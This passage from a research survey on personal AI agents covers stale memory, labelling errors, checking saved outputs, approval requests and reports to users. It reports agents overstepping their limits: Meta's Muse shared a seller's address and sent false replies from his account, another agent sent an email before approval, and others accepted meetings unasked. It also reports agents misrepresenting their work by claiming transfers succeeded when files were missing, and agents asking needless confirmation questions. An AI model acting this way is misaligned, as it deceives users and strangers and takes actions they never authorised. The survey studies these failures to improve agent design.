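5. A separate check looks for superseded facts that the question takes for granted. If it finds one, the software gives the model both the old and the current fact.

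Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 300 questions about 100 invented cases, and it answered 99 per cent correctly. The best alternative, which linked related notes but did not track whether they were still valid, answered 90 per cent correctly. A simplified imitation of CUPMEM reached 80 per cent, but it did not search for affected facts in other areas as the full system does, so this is not a fair test of CUPMEM.

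The researchers removed one part of PACMI at a time. Without the check for outdated assumptions, errors on the 100 loaded questions rose from 3 to 50. Without the spread along links, errors on all 300 questions rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Most of the measured benefit therefore came from the check for outdated assumptions. Each case had only six old memories, so the model usually saw the new evidence even without the links. Links might matter more in a large archive, but the study did not test one. PACMI also needed 400 extra model calls, compared with 100 for the best alternative.

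The links are a bigger obstacle, because Wang and colleagues supplied them by hand, and software that records them automatically would probably miss some. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) examined memories that their cited sources did not fully support, and found the missing support elsewhere in the earlier history for nearly 60 per cent of them.

Some dependencies are never recorded. Few people tell an assistant that cycling to work depends on having healthy legs, so the records would not link the commute to the user's health. PACMI could still catch the conflict in step 2 if the model detected that the cast contradicts the cycling note. CUPMEM's prediction of affected areas suits this case better because it draws on general knowledge rather than recorded links.

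### The risk of discarding facts that are still true

An agent that doubted every old fact would pass all of STALE's direct questions, because every scenario contains a real change. Similarly, every memory linked to a superseded one in PACMI's test was out of date, so the test can't show whether invalidation also reaches linked memories that are still correct.

Sun and He measured the risk of wrongly marking true facts as stale, using 277 examples, most of which contained no relevant change. Their earlier checker caught 97.5 per cent of real changes but raised false alarms in 5 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of example. The later version cut false alarms to between 0 and 5 per cent but caught fewer real changes (87.5 per cent).

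The later version also often asked the user for confirmation, and model judges rated 56 to 94 per cent of these questions as unnecessary. When Sun and He removed the questions and kept only the corrections, the STALE score fell from 73.6 to 72.3 per cent, and the share of answers that the software rewrote unnecessarily fell from 80 to 3 per cent. The full version cost about $0.34 per scenario and added about five seconds to each answer.

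A new lease in Portland may mean that the user has moved, or that the user is helping a daughter who is starting college there. An agent does not need to ask which is true before recommending a film, but it should ask before sending a parcel to the stored address or the Portland one.

An agent can also discard a true fact because of a false note it wrote itself. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the stored memories of two agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, and found that 86 to 100 per cent of the stored suggestions that the user had never responded to appeared as confirmed facts. If an agent suggests taking the tram and then records "commutes by tram", a system like CUPMEM could archive a valid note about cycling.

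CUPMEM and PACMI both limit the damage by archiving old facts instead of deleting them. Wang and colleagues also tested a system that rewrote memories in place, and it correctly answered only 42 per cent of questions about the past. In one case, it had replaced Berlin with Singapore as the user's home and could no longer identify the previous one.

An archive also lets the agent restore a fact. The cast comes off after six weeks and the user may start cycling again, but neither STALE nor PACMI's test covers facts that become true again. Chao and colleagues set the date of each STALE question by having a model estimate how long the change would keep affecting the user's request. An agent could likewise store an estimated date with the note about the cast, and ask then whether the user is cycling again.

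## Producing correctly labelled outputs and saving them in the right place

Suppose the agent has read Thursday's message and knows that dinner is at Marta's, 9 Quay Road. To act on this, it has to fill in labels such as a recipient, folder, start time and file name, and it can make an execution error in any of them.

### Seven kinds of label

The errors in this table are invented, but all of them would get past ordinary software.

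| Label | Example of an error | Why the software accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Category of a message | Priya's change of address goes into "Newsletters" | The folder exists |
| Relation of a person | The address book lists the user's sister as a colleague | "Colleague" is a permitted value |
| Recipient | The email goes to the other Leila | The address is real |
| Table field | The "number of guests" column contains 9, the house number | 9 is a number |
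| File name | The new guest list takes the name of last month's and replaces it | The name is valid |
| Date and time zone | The calendar entry starts an hour late | The time is valid |
| Caption in a slide or image | A map shows Marta's name beside the wrong building | The software doesn't read the picture |

These errors are separate from earlier ones, such as using evidence about the wrong person, and from labels that the agent invents and then uses in its replies.

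Time zones can cause errors even when the agent copies the hour correctly. London is usually five hours ahead of New York, but the United States moves its clocks forward earlier in March than Britain does. A call at 10 a.m. in New York on 16 March 2026 was therefore at 2 p.m. in London, and an agent that added five hours would have entered 3 p.m. It is safer for the agent to enter the local time with the name of its time zone and let the calendar convert it.

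Tools can also change a correct value. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft test of email agents, reports that its simulated calendar dropped fractions of an hour, which would shorten a 90-minute meeting to an hour.

### Sorting an inbox

People rarely know how well an agent sorts their mail, because the only labels they have are the agent's own. In *Measure Before You Train*, Lucca (2026) checked the labels of Foyer, an email agent with a single user. The user reviewed 231 real emails in Italian and English and labelled each one by type (request, update, offer, newsletter, spam or other) and urgency. The user also marked whether each email needed a reply, needed action within 48 hours or was noise the agent could ignore.

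The types Foyer displayed were right for 28 per cent of the emails. Labelling every email an update would have been right for 57 per cent. Many of Foyer's labels came from keyword rules, which classed an email as an offer if "price" appeared in its subject or opening line. Others came from an earlier language model. The score was low partly because 32 emails were labelled "client", a type Lucca later dropped. Counting all 32 as correct would have raised the score to only about 42 per cent.

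Lucca then compared other systems on the same emails. The trained classifier is a simple statistical program that learned from about 200 of the user's labelled emails. Gemma is an open language model from Google, and Nimble and Jev are "decision models", which choose from a list of options instead of writing text. The last column counts emails that needed a reply or a task but that the system would have ignored.

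| System | Type | Urgency | Needs a reply | Noise | Wrongly ignored, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label every time | 57.1% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 51.5% | – |
| Trained classifier | 78.8% | 73.6% | 83.1% | 90.0% | 12 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 74.0% | 62.8% | 79.6% | 80.9% | 3 |
| Nimble v4-max | 70.1% | 71.4% | 80.5% | 85.7% | 8 |
| Jev | 72.7% | 55.0% | 79.2% | 78.3% | 3 |

The trained classifier was the most accurate on every label but ignored four times as many important emails as Gemma. Gemma, however, would have created more useless tasks (19 of 24) than the classifier (2 of 7).

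Which system is better depends on how bad it is to miss an important email. Lucca counts *c* points for each important email ignored, 1 for each useless task, 0.5 for each useless draft and 1 for each piece of noise left in the inbox. The classifier's errors then add up to 12*c* + 9.5 points and Gemma's to 3*c* + 69.5, so Gemma is better if a missed email is worse than about 6.7 useless tasks. The sample is too small to show a clear winner, and Lucca did not test the largest commercial models.

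Lucca's results also suggest a remedy for mistakes like Spark's "close friend" label. Gemma correctly inferred the sender's relation to the user from a single email 60 per cent of the time, only ten points better than always giving the most common answer. Copying the relation from another email from the same address was right 98.6 per cent of the time, but this was possible only for the 63 per cent of emails whose sender appeared more than once. An agent should therefore store relations in the address book and ask the user about new senders.

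Category names need explanations too. On a harder set of 352 emails, Nimble chose the right project 28 per cent of the time when given only the project names, and 68 per cent of the time with a one-line description of each project.

### Why most urgent flags can be wrong

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive and 20 of them are urgent. An agent flags 90 per cent of the urgent ones, which is 18, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980, which is 49. The user sees 67 flagged messages, and the agent's precision, the share of its flags that are right, is only about 27 per cent.

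If *p* is the share of messages that are urgent, *r* the share of urgent messages the agent catches, and *f* the share of other messages it wrongly flags, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The precision is low because urgent messages are rare. If 200 of the 1,000 messages were urgent, the same agent would flag 180 of them and 40 non-urgent ones, so its precision would be 82 per cent.

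With 20 urgent messages, catching all of them would raise precision only to 29 per cent. Cutting the wrong flags from 5 to 1 per cent would raise precision to about 65 per cent. An agent can usually reduce wrong flags by flagging only when it is more confident, but it will then tend to miss more urgent messages.

Overall accuracy is misleading here because few messages need flagging. The agent in the example labels 94.9 per cent of messages correctly, but an agent that never flags anything scores 98 per cent. Similarly, only 20 of the 231 emails in Lucca's inbox needed action within 48 hours, so always answering "no" was 91 per cent accurate. No model did better without training on the user's labels. Nimble would have created 33 tasks, 28 of them useless.

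### Text in charts and images

Image models draw text as part of the picture, so a spell-checker can't read it. In one example from *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026), a diagram of a cell-signalling pathway contained the label "mTJRC1", a garbled form of mTORC1.

In *IGenBench*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured such errors in infographics. They wrote 600 prompts based on real infographics, included the data to show in each prompt, and gave the prompts to ten image models. Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered 5,259 yes-or-no questions about each model's images, such as whether the title was right. Its scores correlated strongly with those of human experts (0.90). The table shows the share of questions each group of images passed.

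| What the questions checked | Best model (Nano Banana Pro) | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Titles | 98% | 54% |
| Legends | 96% | 46% |
| Annotations | 93% | 40% |
| Axes | 93% | 40% |
| All data present | 84% | 21% |
| All questions | 90% | 39% |
| Images with no errors | 49% | 7% |

The best model passed 90 per cent of the questions but got fewer than half of the images entirely right. Each image had an average of 8.8 questions, so if errors fell at random, about 40 per cent of images (0.9 to the power of 8.8) would have none. The real figure is a little higher because errors cluster in the same images. Some errors are easy to overlook, such as when the best model drew 16 circles for a chart of the 15 most visited websites.

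*InfoAgent* (Li, Li et al., 2026) raised the share of entirely correct images on the same test to 59 per cent. Its software draws exact text and numbers as editable objects, links each one to the passage that supports it, and repairs the parts that fail a check. When a language model wrote the whole graphic as code, without these links and repairs, only 32 per cent of the images were entirely correct.

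A label must be in the right place as well as correctly worded. Li and colleagues give the example of a callout with the right percentage whose arrow points to the wrong segment of a chart. Editing can also damage correct labels. *InfoEdit* (2026) reports that GPT-Image-2 sometimes cut off new labels or rewrote text elsewhere in the image. An agent should therefore recheck the whole image after even a small change.

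### STAGE-Claw: checking what the agent saved

An agent can also write the right content and save it where the user won't look for it. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE-Claw*, tested for this by examining the user's files and apps after an agent had finished. They built and ran each task as follows:

1. The researchers supplied a short hint, such as "AI Conference Tracker". Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned it into a request, instructions for setting up the files and accounts, a hidden correct result and a scoring program. In this task, the agent has to reconcile conference schedules with email updates, write an attendance plan and create calendar events, reminders and notes.
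2. The model added complications such as conflicting sources, old drafts, nicknames and mixed date formats.
3. A separate checking agent assessed whether the task was complete, hard enough and possible to score objectively. It also set up the task twice to confirm that the starting state was the same. Tasks that scored below 80 out of 100 went back for repair, and the average task needed 2.67 rounds.
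4. Human reviewers examined 46 candidates and kept 40. Each finished task cost about $35 to $40 to build.
5. A new copy of OpenClaw received the request and the prepared accounts, but not the correct result.
6. When it stopped, software recorded the final state and the scoring program compared it with the correct result.

For files, the software computes a hash, a short code that changes if the name or contents change. It also records the next 30 days of calendar events, the names of reminders, the titles of notes, and the number and status of relevant emails. A note can have the right title but the wrong text, so the quality of the test also depends on what each scoring program checks.

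Liang and colleagues ran 11 models once on each task and counted a score above 60 out of 100 as a pass. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with an average score of 77.1 and a pass rate of 80 per cent. MiniMax-M2.7 did worst, with an average of 47.5 and a pass rate of 35 per cent. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could, which may have lowered the scores.

They then sorted the errors in the failed runs:

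| Error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Missing, incomplete or misdirected writes to real tools | 95.4% |
| Invalid format, such as a wrong file name or missing field | 75.0% |
| Errors in choosing or reconciling sources | 69.7% |
| Inadequate checking | 59.2% |
| Missing information | 52.6% |
| Unfinished work | 49.3% |
| Unwanted or unsupported output | 44.1% |

A failed run can count in several rows, so the figures add up to 445 per cent. Failed runs had about four and a half kinds of error on average, and at least 70 per cent of them had both a write error and a format error. The table therefore can't show which error caused a run to fail, or how many runs would have passed if the agent had written everything to the right place.

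The percentages also exclude successful runs. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 20 per cent of its tasks. If write errors contributed to 95 per cent of those failures, as they did in the others, they contributed to failure in about 19 per cent of all its runs.

When commands for apps such as the calendar or email failed, the recorded cause was always an error while the tool was running. Some missing entries may therefore be due to unreliable connections between OpenClaw and the apps rather than mistakes by the model.

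In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote a good briefing on a company's competitors, resolving conflicting prices and leaving out a competitor that was only a rumour. But the run failed because the model saved the meetings in a calendar file and the notes in a text document, and added nothing to Apple Calendar or Apple Notes. A user who relied on the calendar would have received no reminder of the meetings.

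To measure the effect of such errors, Liang and colleagues ran a version in which agents only had to describe the changes in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose from 59.8 to 66.7 and Qwen3.5-Plus's from 59.7 to 64.6. Both models still lost about a third of the points, which suggests that writing to the right place was only part of the difficulty.

The right information also helped less when irrelevant notes surrounded it. In four tasks, the researchers moved key requirements into the agent's memory, and Qwen3.5-Plus averaged 67.3. Its score fell to 44.0 when they added irrelevant notes around the same facts.

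### Fixed lists and format validation

The simplest check is a fixed list of permitted labels, which stops an agent from creating both "Bills" and "Invoices" for the same kind of email. Software can enforce the list as the model writes by blocking any token that would lead to a label not on it. This technique, called constrained decoding, can also force a whole tool call or table row into the required format.

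If the list omits the right label, however, the agent has to choose a wrong one. For example, the list might offer "friend", "colleague" and "family" but not "partner". Adding "none" helps only if the model reserves it for cases where no other label fits. In Lucca's test, models that saw only project names chose "none" too often, and at most 22 per cent of those answers were right.

Format validation checks whether every required field is present and contains the right type of value. It can catch a missing date or a word in a number column, but not an incorrect date or number. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured the gap between correct format and correct values in 21 models, including one from their own company. Each model had to copy facts from a source into a record with fixed fields.

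On 5,000 records based on written text, GPT-5.4 produced the required format 99.9 per cent of the time, but it filled in 82.5 per cent of the values correctly and got only 48.6 per cent of the records entirely right. In one record based on a meeting, a model gave the target age group as "25 to 35" instead of "15 to 35 years", an error that changes who the product is for even though the field is correctly formatted.

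The scoring was strict. "United States" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "American", and correct items in the wrong order also lost points. The true error rate is therefore lower than the measured rate, although an exact match matters for an email address or a booking number.

Enforcing the format made the values only slightly more accurate. On the meeting transcripts, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of valid records from 86.0 to 95.6 per cent, but its share of correct values rose only from 23.7 to 27.0 per cent. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar result for tool calls. Two models that already wrote valid calls chose the right function and values no more often when software enforced the format.

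Strict formats can make a long form harder to complete. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), a model that writes freely can skip a difficult field and still get the others right, but constrained decoding may not allow this. Enforcing the format produced no valid records for company filings with 369 fields. An agent would probably do better to fill in a long form in smaller parts and leave a field blank when the source doesn't contain the answer.

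### Reading the account back

After writing to an account, an agent can read it again to check that the change is there. If Qwen3.5-Plus had searched Apple Calendar for the meetings, it would have found none.

A check of an agent's work has to look where the user asked for the result. In *StateAct* (2026), a separate agent does this check. It sees the user's request and the computer, but not the first agent's account of its work. It has to find the calendar, file or spreadsheet that the user named, and it rejects evidence that exists only in another file. If something is missing, the first agent gets up to three chances to fix it.

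A check must also cover the whole request. In *EmailBench*, an agent had to sort unread messages into three folders. It made 29 tool calls, created the three folders twice and ran out of steps before it finished, but all six automatic checks passed. To confirm that the right messages are in a folder, the agent would have to list the folder's contents and compare them with the messages it meant to move, not just check that the folder exists.

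The simulated mailbox may have contributed to this failure, because it kept showing messages in their original places after the agent had moved them. A synced copy can mislead a real agent in the same way.

Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, studied this problem in a real file-storage service with several sites. Seven models had to copy a file to a particular site and confirm its arrival within 30 seconds. In 23 of 56 normal runs, the file did not arrive in time, but the agents reported success in 21 of them. In 20 of those 21 runs, they had read something back first:

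- In six runs, the agent saw that the file was missing and still reported success.
- In five, it took a successfully submitted transfer as proof that the file had arrived.
- In five, the file did arrive, but after the deadline.
- In four, the agent looked at the total size of a folder and mistook it for the size of the file.

Some models gave a site's display name where the service needed its internal identifier. The service accepted the command, but nothing changed at the intended site. In a later comparison, the researchers told the models the exact target, the deadline and what counted as success, and commands with the wrong target fell from 10 in 56 runs to none. A personal agent can similarly use the folder or contact identifier returned by a search instead of typing a name from memory.

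Orzechowski and colleagues also had a separate program check the site every three seconds and accept the task as complete only when the file was there. All 56 normal runs then succeeded, 29 of them after a failed first attempt. This raised costs by 5 to 17 per cent for the two models whose costs the researchers recorded. But the program checked only that the file was the expected size, so it would have accepted a different file of the same size.

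Checking too early can also mislead an agent. If a new calendar entry takes a minute to appear, an agent that looks after five seconds may create a duplicate. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) lets a check return "unknown" as well as "true" or "false". The agent can then wait and look again, which is safe because reading doesn't change anything.

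### Comparing each label with its source

Reading a calendar entry back confirms that the calendar contains what the agent wrote, but it won't catch a meeting entered at 3 p.m. when the time in the invitation is 2 p.m. To catch this error, the agent has to keep a link from each value to the passage it came from and compare the two before saving.

Ordinary software can compare names, amounts and booking numbers, recalculate totals, and convert times between zones. A model has to judge labels that depend on meaning, such as whether a message is a request, and it may repeat the original mistake.

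Links to sources reduce errors but don't remove them. Li and colleagues tested 200 infographic requests, each supplied with evidence, and only 28.5 per cent of the images passed every check after repair. A label can also match an outdated source, such as Monday's invitation.

Some labels cannot be checked against a passage in the text. Two people who had not seen the original labels sorted 60 of the emails in Lucca's study. They largely agreed with the user on the type of message, but each thought only five emails needed a reply, while the user had marked 18. The text of an email may not show whether its recipient would want to answer it. An agent can learn this from the user's past replies, or leave the email in the inbox for the user to decide.

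## Asking for approval and reporting back to the user

An error is easier to fix when the user sees it early. If the agent drafts the dinner email with Monday's address, 14 Alder Street, where the kitchen is flooded, a user who spots the mistake in the draft can correct it in seconds. An hour after the agent has sent the email, the user has to write to the sister again. If nobody notices, the sister will go to the wrong flat on Saturday evening.

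Since a wrong address can look plausible in a draft, a good approval request for the dinner email would also include:

- the source of the address, with a link to Priya's message
- the date of that message, since a user who sees "Monday" may remember that Priya wrote again on Thursday
- the exact action, including the full email address, so that the user can tell which Leila will receive the message
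- anything the agent left undone, such as looking for later messages or updating the calendar.

The same details help after the agent has acted, when the user may still have time to correct a mistake. Automatic checks on outputs can't replace these details, because software can't catch a change the user heard about by phone.

### How Muse arranged a sale without telling its user

Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September and let Muse handle the sale. Within a day, he learned that a stranger had come to his home late at night to collect it, Grantham-Philips reported for the Associated Press in October. Muse had agreed to the sale and given the buyer Robb's address. When the buyer arrived, Muse replied from Robb's account that Robb was there.

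Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) relays more details from the Guardian. The buyer brought his wife and daughter and waited 20 minutes before giving up. An hour later he received an apology from Robb's account that began "Hey really sorry about tonight". He believed throughout that he was writing to Robb.

When Robb asked Muse to handle his Marketplace messages, he could choose "Allow One Time" or "Allow Always". He chose "Allow Always", which let Muse answer every Marketplace message with the information he had provided, including the pickup address. He had expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer.

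| What Muse did | Approval | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Said the keyboard was available | Covered by "Allow Always" | Correct |
| Agreed a price | Robb expected a separate request and got none | Robb complained that Muse accepted lowball offers |
| Sent the address | Disputed: Robb had entered it for pickup but says he never agreed to share it with buyers | Correct |
| Said "yep I'm here!" | No specific approval | False, and Muse had not asked Robb where he was |
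| Apologised for getting "tied up" | No specific approval | False, since Robb did not know about the meeting |

Better retrieval would not have prevented this, because the address was right and no stored file could show where Robb was that evening. Muse could only have found out by asking him. Telling Robb about the sale would also have helped, because the buyer arrived several hours after getting the address and Robb would have had time to cancel.

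Muse later told Robb that it had wrongly treated the pickup location and the approval for automatic replies as permission to share the address. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause because the model wrote it after the event, but it fits the permission settings. David Singleton of Meta responded that in similar cases the company had found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Both accounts could be true if users misunderstand what they are permitting. Robb said Meta had promised to make the option clearer.

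Robb told Muse to stop giving out the address and asked friends to test it. He said it gave the address to five people. For another item, Muse suggested that he would accept $100 less than his minimum, which Meta acknowledged was an error. Software could have caught that mistake without another approval request by comparing the offer with the minimum.

An agent can also act while the user is still deciding. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes drafting a reply to a company's press contact with an agent called Instinct, which sent the email before Bhatia had approved the final text. No harm followed, and Bhatia then told Instinct to always ask first. Robb's experience suggests that such an instruction may not be enough unless the software also blocks unapproved actions.

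### When the user can't understand the reply

A report helps only if the user can understand it. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on this in October. Each model worked on four projects: finding mislabelled examples in a dataset, answering questions about long documents, changing a subscription price and redesigning a software product's introduction for new users. Each project had 15 scripted user messages, so the models wrote 480 replies in total.

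Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, took the requester's place. It saw the requester's messages and files and the agent's earlier replies, but not the agent's tool calls, search results or notes. It judged each reply in two steps:

1. It listed the questions that the requester would need answered to understand the reply, such as which paper "R07" refers to. It also looked for a sentence that answered the request.
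2. It searched for the answers in the reply and in everything else the requester had seen, and had to quote a passage for each one. A question with no such passage counted as an information gap.

A reply failed if it had at least one gap, did not answer the request or was in the wrong language. The table shows the results, with a separate column for replies that followed three or more rounds of tool calls.

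| Model | Replies that failed | Replies with a gap | Failed after three or more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 78% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65% | 63% | 71% |
| MiniMax M3 | 53% | 37% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 42% | 68% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 43% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 50% | 42% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48% | 45% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 20% | 54% |
| All | 54% | 46% | 70% |

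Replies tended to fail most often after long stretches of work, when the user depends on them most. This may partly explain Claude Opus 5's result, since it typically made five rounds of tool calls before replying, while GPT-5.6 Sol made one. But two-thirds of the replies Claude gave without making any tool calls also failed.

To check the reader model, five people judged 300 replies under the same conditions as the model. The model agreed with their majority verdict 82 per cent of the time. After correcting for chance, its agreement was about as high as that of the individual judges. It was sometimes too strict, failing 34 of the 109 replies that most of the judges could follow. In a later comparison, though, people failed 52 per cent of the agents' original replies and the model failed 51 per cent.

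The 258 failed replies contained 475 gaps. A reply could fail in several ways:

| Problem | Share of failed replies |
|---|---|
| Pointed to material the requester had never seen | 46.1% |
| Used a coined label | 42.2% |
| Did not answer the request | 28.3% |
| Left an established technical term unexplained | 23.6% |
| Was in the wrong language | 6.6% |
| Left out necessary background | 1.6% |

A coined label is a name the agent invents while working and then uses in messages to the user without explaining it. One reply contained "crn_hierbm25_L", which no one could understand without reading the agent's notes.

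Jiang and colleagues searched each agent's context for the first appearance of the labels it had coined. They found that 24.2 per cent first appeared in files the agent had written, 5.6 per cent in other tool calls and 23.2 per cent in project memory, which consisted of documents from earlier sessions. So more than half of the labels existed before the agent began its reply. Using coined labels in replies is avoidable, since none of GPT-5.6 Sol's 18 failed replies contained one.

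The researchers then tried several remedies at 256 points in the same projects. In the simplest, they told the model that the user had not seen its work. A longer message also listed what the reply had to include: an answer to the latest message, what the agent had done, the result, the next step, where to check the evidence and a definition of every unfamiliar name. In a third approach, DeepSeek V4 Pro used the full record of the work to rewrite the finished reply to meet the same requirements.

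| Remedy | Replies that failed | Errors and omissions per reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 1.41 |
| Notice about the user | 50% | 1.34 |
| List of requirements | 43% | 1.07 |
| Rewriting by a second model | 36% | 1.13 |

Telling the model what to write helped, but telling it who would read the reply made little difference. People who compared originals and rewrites without knowing which was which confirmed that rewriting helped, as they judged 52 per cent of the originals and 32 per cent of the rewrites inadequate. Rewriting did not reduce GLM-5.3's failures, and MiniMax M3 failed slightly more often when given the list of requirements, although 32 replies per model are too few to rule out chance.

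Generating several replies and choosing the best could help further, but an agent would need a reliable way to pick a usable one. When given the requirements, one small Qwen model wrote a usable reply on its first attempt at 52 per cent of the points tested. In four attempts, it wrote at least one usable reply at 84 per cent of the points.

These were long research and business projects, so a report on a dinner email would probably contain fewer labels invented by the agent. But an agent that saves the guests as "SatDin-B" in its memory could tell the user in a later session that it has "emailed SatDin-B". A personal agent should also give the date of its evidence, which the researchers did not include in their list of requirements.

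### What users notice and how they recover

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) describes an early study, from 2025, of 31 people using two agents, Operator and Manus. Participants planned a holiday, made slides or decided how to spend $2,000 on their own development. The tasks were deliberately simple and most people completed them, but participants misjudged what the agents could do. The agents acted as if they had people's trust without showing that they deserved it, and they overwhelmed people with communication. They also did not adapt to different ways of working together, and were poor at judging their own limits and progress. The participants were new to agents and the products have since changed, so the study is mainly useful as history.

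*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) studied more experienced users. The researchers first collected 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described an agent doing delegated work in a way the user had not expected. They sorted these failures into 23 categories. One is "execution misrepresentation", in which the agent reports doing something it did not do. For example, one user found that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged. Another is "under-escalation", in which the agent takes a consequential step without asking, while "over-escalation" is asking when the user wanted it to proceed.

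In July and August, 73 experienced users each read about five of these categories, with an example of each, and rated from 1 to 5 how serious and how easy to notice they would be. Users generally expected the categories they rated more serious to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). They rated both under-escalation and execution misrepresentation as serious and hard to notice. Over-escalation scored only 1.93 for seriousness, compared with 4.14 for exposing private information.

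People who had experienced a failure considered it less serious and were more willing to keep delegating than people who had only read about it. They also found it easier to notice than people who thought it plausible but had not experienced it. This may be because experience teaches people what to look for, or because people can report only the failures they noticed. Someone who didn't notice that their agent had skipped a file would answer that this had never happened.

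Users' memory of failures is also unreliable. Only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure of this kind before seeing examples. No participant mentioned excessive flattery or apology unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it said they had experienced it. The number of Reddit posts about a failure was no better at predicting how many participants had experienced it. A company that relies on complaints to find its agent's errors will therefore miss many of them.

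Participants also described how they would recover from each failure. The most common long-term measure was to change the agent's instructions, which made up 36 per cent of the suggestions. People tended to check the work themselves when an agent misreported it, and to change the agent's permissions when it overstepped its authority. One participant compared the files before and after the agent's changes, discarded everything and redid the task by hand. That person now reviews the list of changes instead of trusting the agent's summary.

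Programmers can recover this way because their tools record every version of a file and can restore an old one, but a user can't take back an email that an agent has sent to the wrong Leila. Nearly half of the participants were software engineers and another third were researchers, so the recovery methods in the study are probably more typical of those groups than of people who use agents for household errands.

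Mittal and colleagues recommend a preview of the agent's plan before it starts, a record organised by goal while it works, and screenshots or a short video replay afterwards, though their study did not test these designs. A goal-based record of the dinner request might have one line for finding the address and another for sending the email, each with its evidence. A chronological log of every search and click contains the same information, but the user has to work out which entries matter.

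### Trust and completion on the same errands

An agent can avoid every unauthorised action by doing nothing, so a fair test must also measure whether it completes its work. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) scored agents on both in September, in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*. They work at Wajo AI, which sells Fo, one of the agents they tested.

Researchers built a simulated world of businesses and people with websites, inboxes and phone lines. A simulated user answered the agent's questions but never volunteered information. In some tasks, the user's wording suggested an action without authorising it. For example, the user might say "see what Dana thinks" about a draft they had not approved for sending. In others, the agent could include a private detail in a group email. Each of these tasks had a matching control in which the agent should go ahead,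 so an agent that refused everything would fail the controls.

The researchers ran each of 104 errands, 60 traps and 147 controls three times. They tested three models with only basic instructions, OpenClaw as installed, and Fo with and without its guardrails (checks that can hold or edit a message before it is sent). "Trust kept" is the share of trap runs in which nothing happened that the user had not agreed to.

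| System | Errands completed | Trust kept on traps | Controls passed | User replies per control run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% | 92% | not recorded |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 50% | 59% | 95% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 72% | 94% | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 75% | 94% | 0.16 |
| Fo without guardrails | 70% | 88% | 93% | 0.40 |
| Fo | 71% | 94% | 91% | 0.42 |

Fo did best on both measures, but its makers also designed the tasks. They reviewed the flagged violations and concluded that none of Fo's 10 was clearly harmful, which an outside group should check. OpenClaw had fewer tools, which explains part of its lower score. Fo's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 in completed errands could be due to chance.

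Comparing the two versions of Fo is more informative because only the guardrails differ. Both versions tried to send much the same unrequested emails, such as one to a moving company that a building manager had suggested. The guardrails held these emails until the user answered. The guardrails raised the trust score by about six points and barely changed the number of completed errands.

The guardrails also removed a detail that the user wanted to share, such as travel dates, from most of the messages they edited. Where no guardrail applied, Fo still overstepped, for example by accepting a meeting on the user's behalf.

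### How often an agent should ask

In the control runs, the user always answered yes, so the replies in the table's last column measure unnecessary interruptions. In 100 control runs, Fo's user had to reply 42 times and GPT-5.6 Sol's 6 times. But in 100 trap runs, Fo would break the user's trust about 6 times and GPT-5.6 Sol about 28 times.

Whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends on how often real requests contain a trap. If 50 in 1,000 did, then at the measured rates Fo would commit about 11 fewer violations than GPT-5.6 Sol but need about 340 extra replies from the user on the harmless requests, or roughly 30 per violation avoided. That many replies would be worthwhile to avoid sending a home address to a stranger, but not to avoid an unnecessary email to a moving company. The guardrails alone needed only about seven extra replies per violation avoided, although this figure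 rests on small differences. Most of Fo's extra questions came from the rest of its design.

The same reasoning applies to a single action. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *d* the chance that the user would notice if asked, *h* the time an unnoticed error would cost and *c* the time it takes to reply. Asking is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *h* > *c*

Suppose, using invented figures, that the dinner email has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the user would catch an error half the time when asked, and a mistake would waste an hour. Asking then saves 90 seconds on average, well above the 15 seconds it takes to reply. For filing a newsletter, where a mistake wastes one minute, asking saves only 1.5 seconds. If the request shows no source or date and the user would catch only a tenth of errors, the saving for the dinner email falls to 18 seconds, and asking is barely worth it.

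There is evidence that agents ask for approval both too rarely and too often. The three models with basic instructions broke the user's trust in 25 to 41 per cent of trap runs, and in the ASTRA-bench tests agents usually went ahead when they should have asked for missing information. Model judges rated most of the confirmation questions from Sun and He's fact-checking software unnecessary. Participants gave over-escalation a low seriousness rating, which seems to favour asking more, but they rated one example at a time. Somebody who gets 20 requests a day may start approving them without reading them, or choose "Allow Always" as Robb did.

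Narrower permissions can reduce the number of approval requests without letting the agent act freely. Robb could have let Muse confirm that the keyboard was available and accept any offer at or above his minimum price, but required it to ask before sharing his address or whereabouts. He would then have had to approve sending this buyer the address, and would have known that somebody was coming.

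## Measuring how often agents complete real users' tasks

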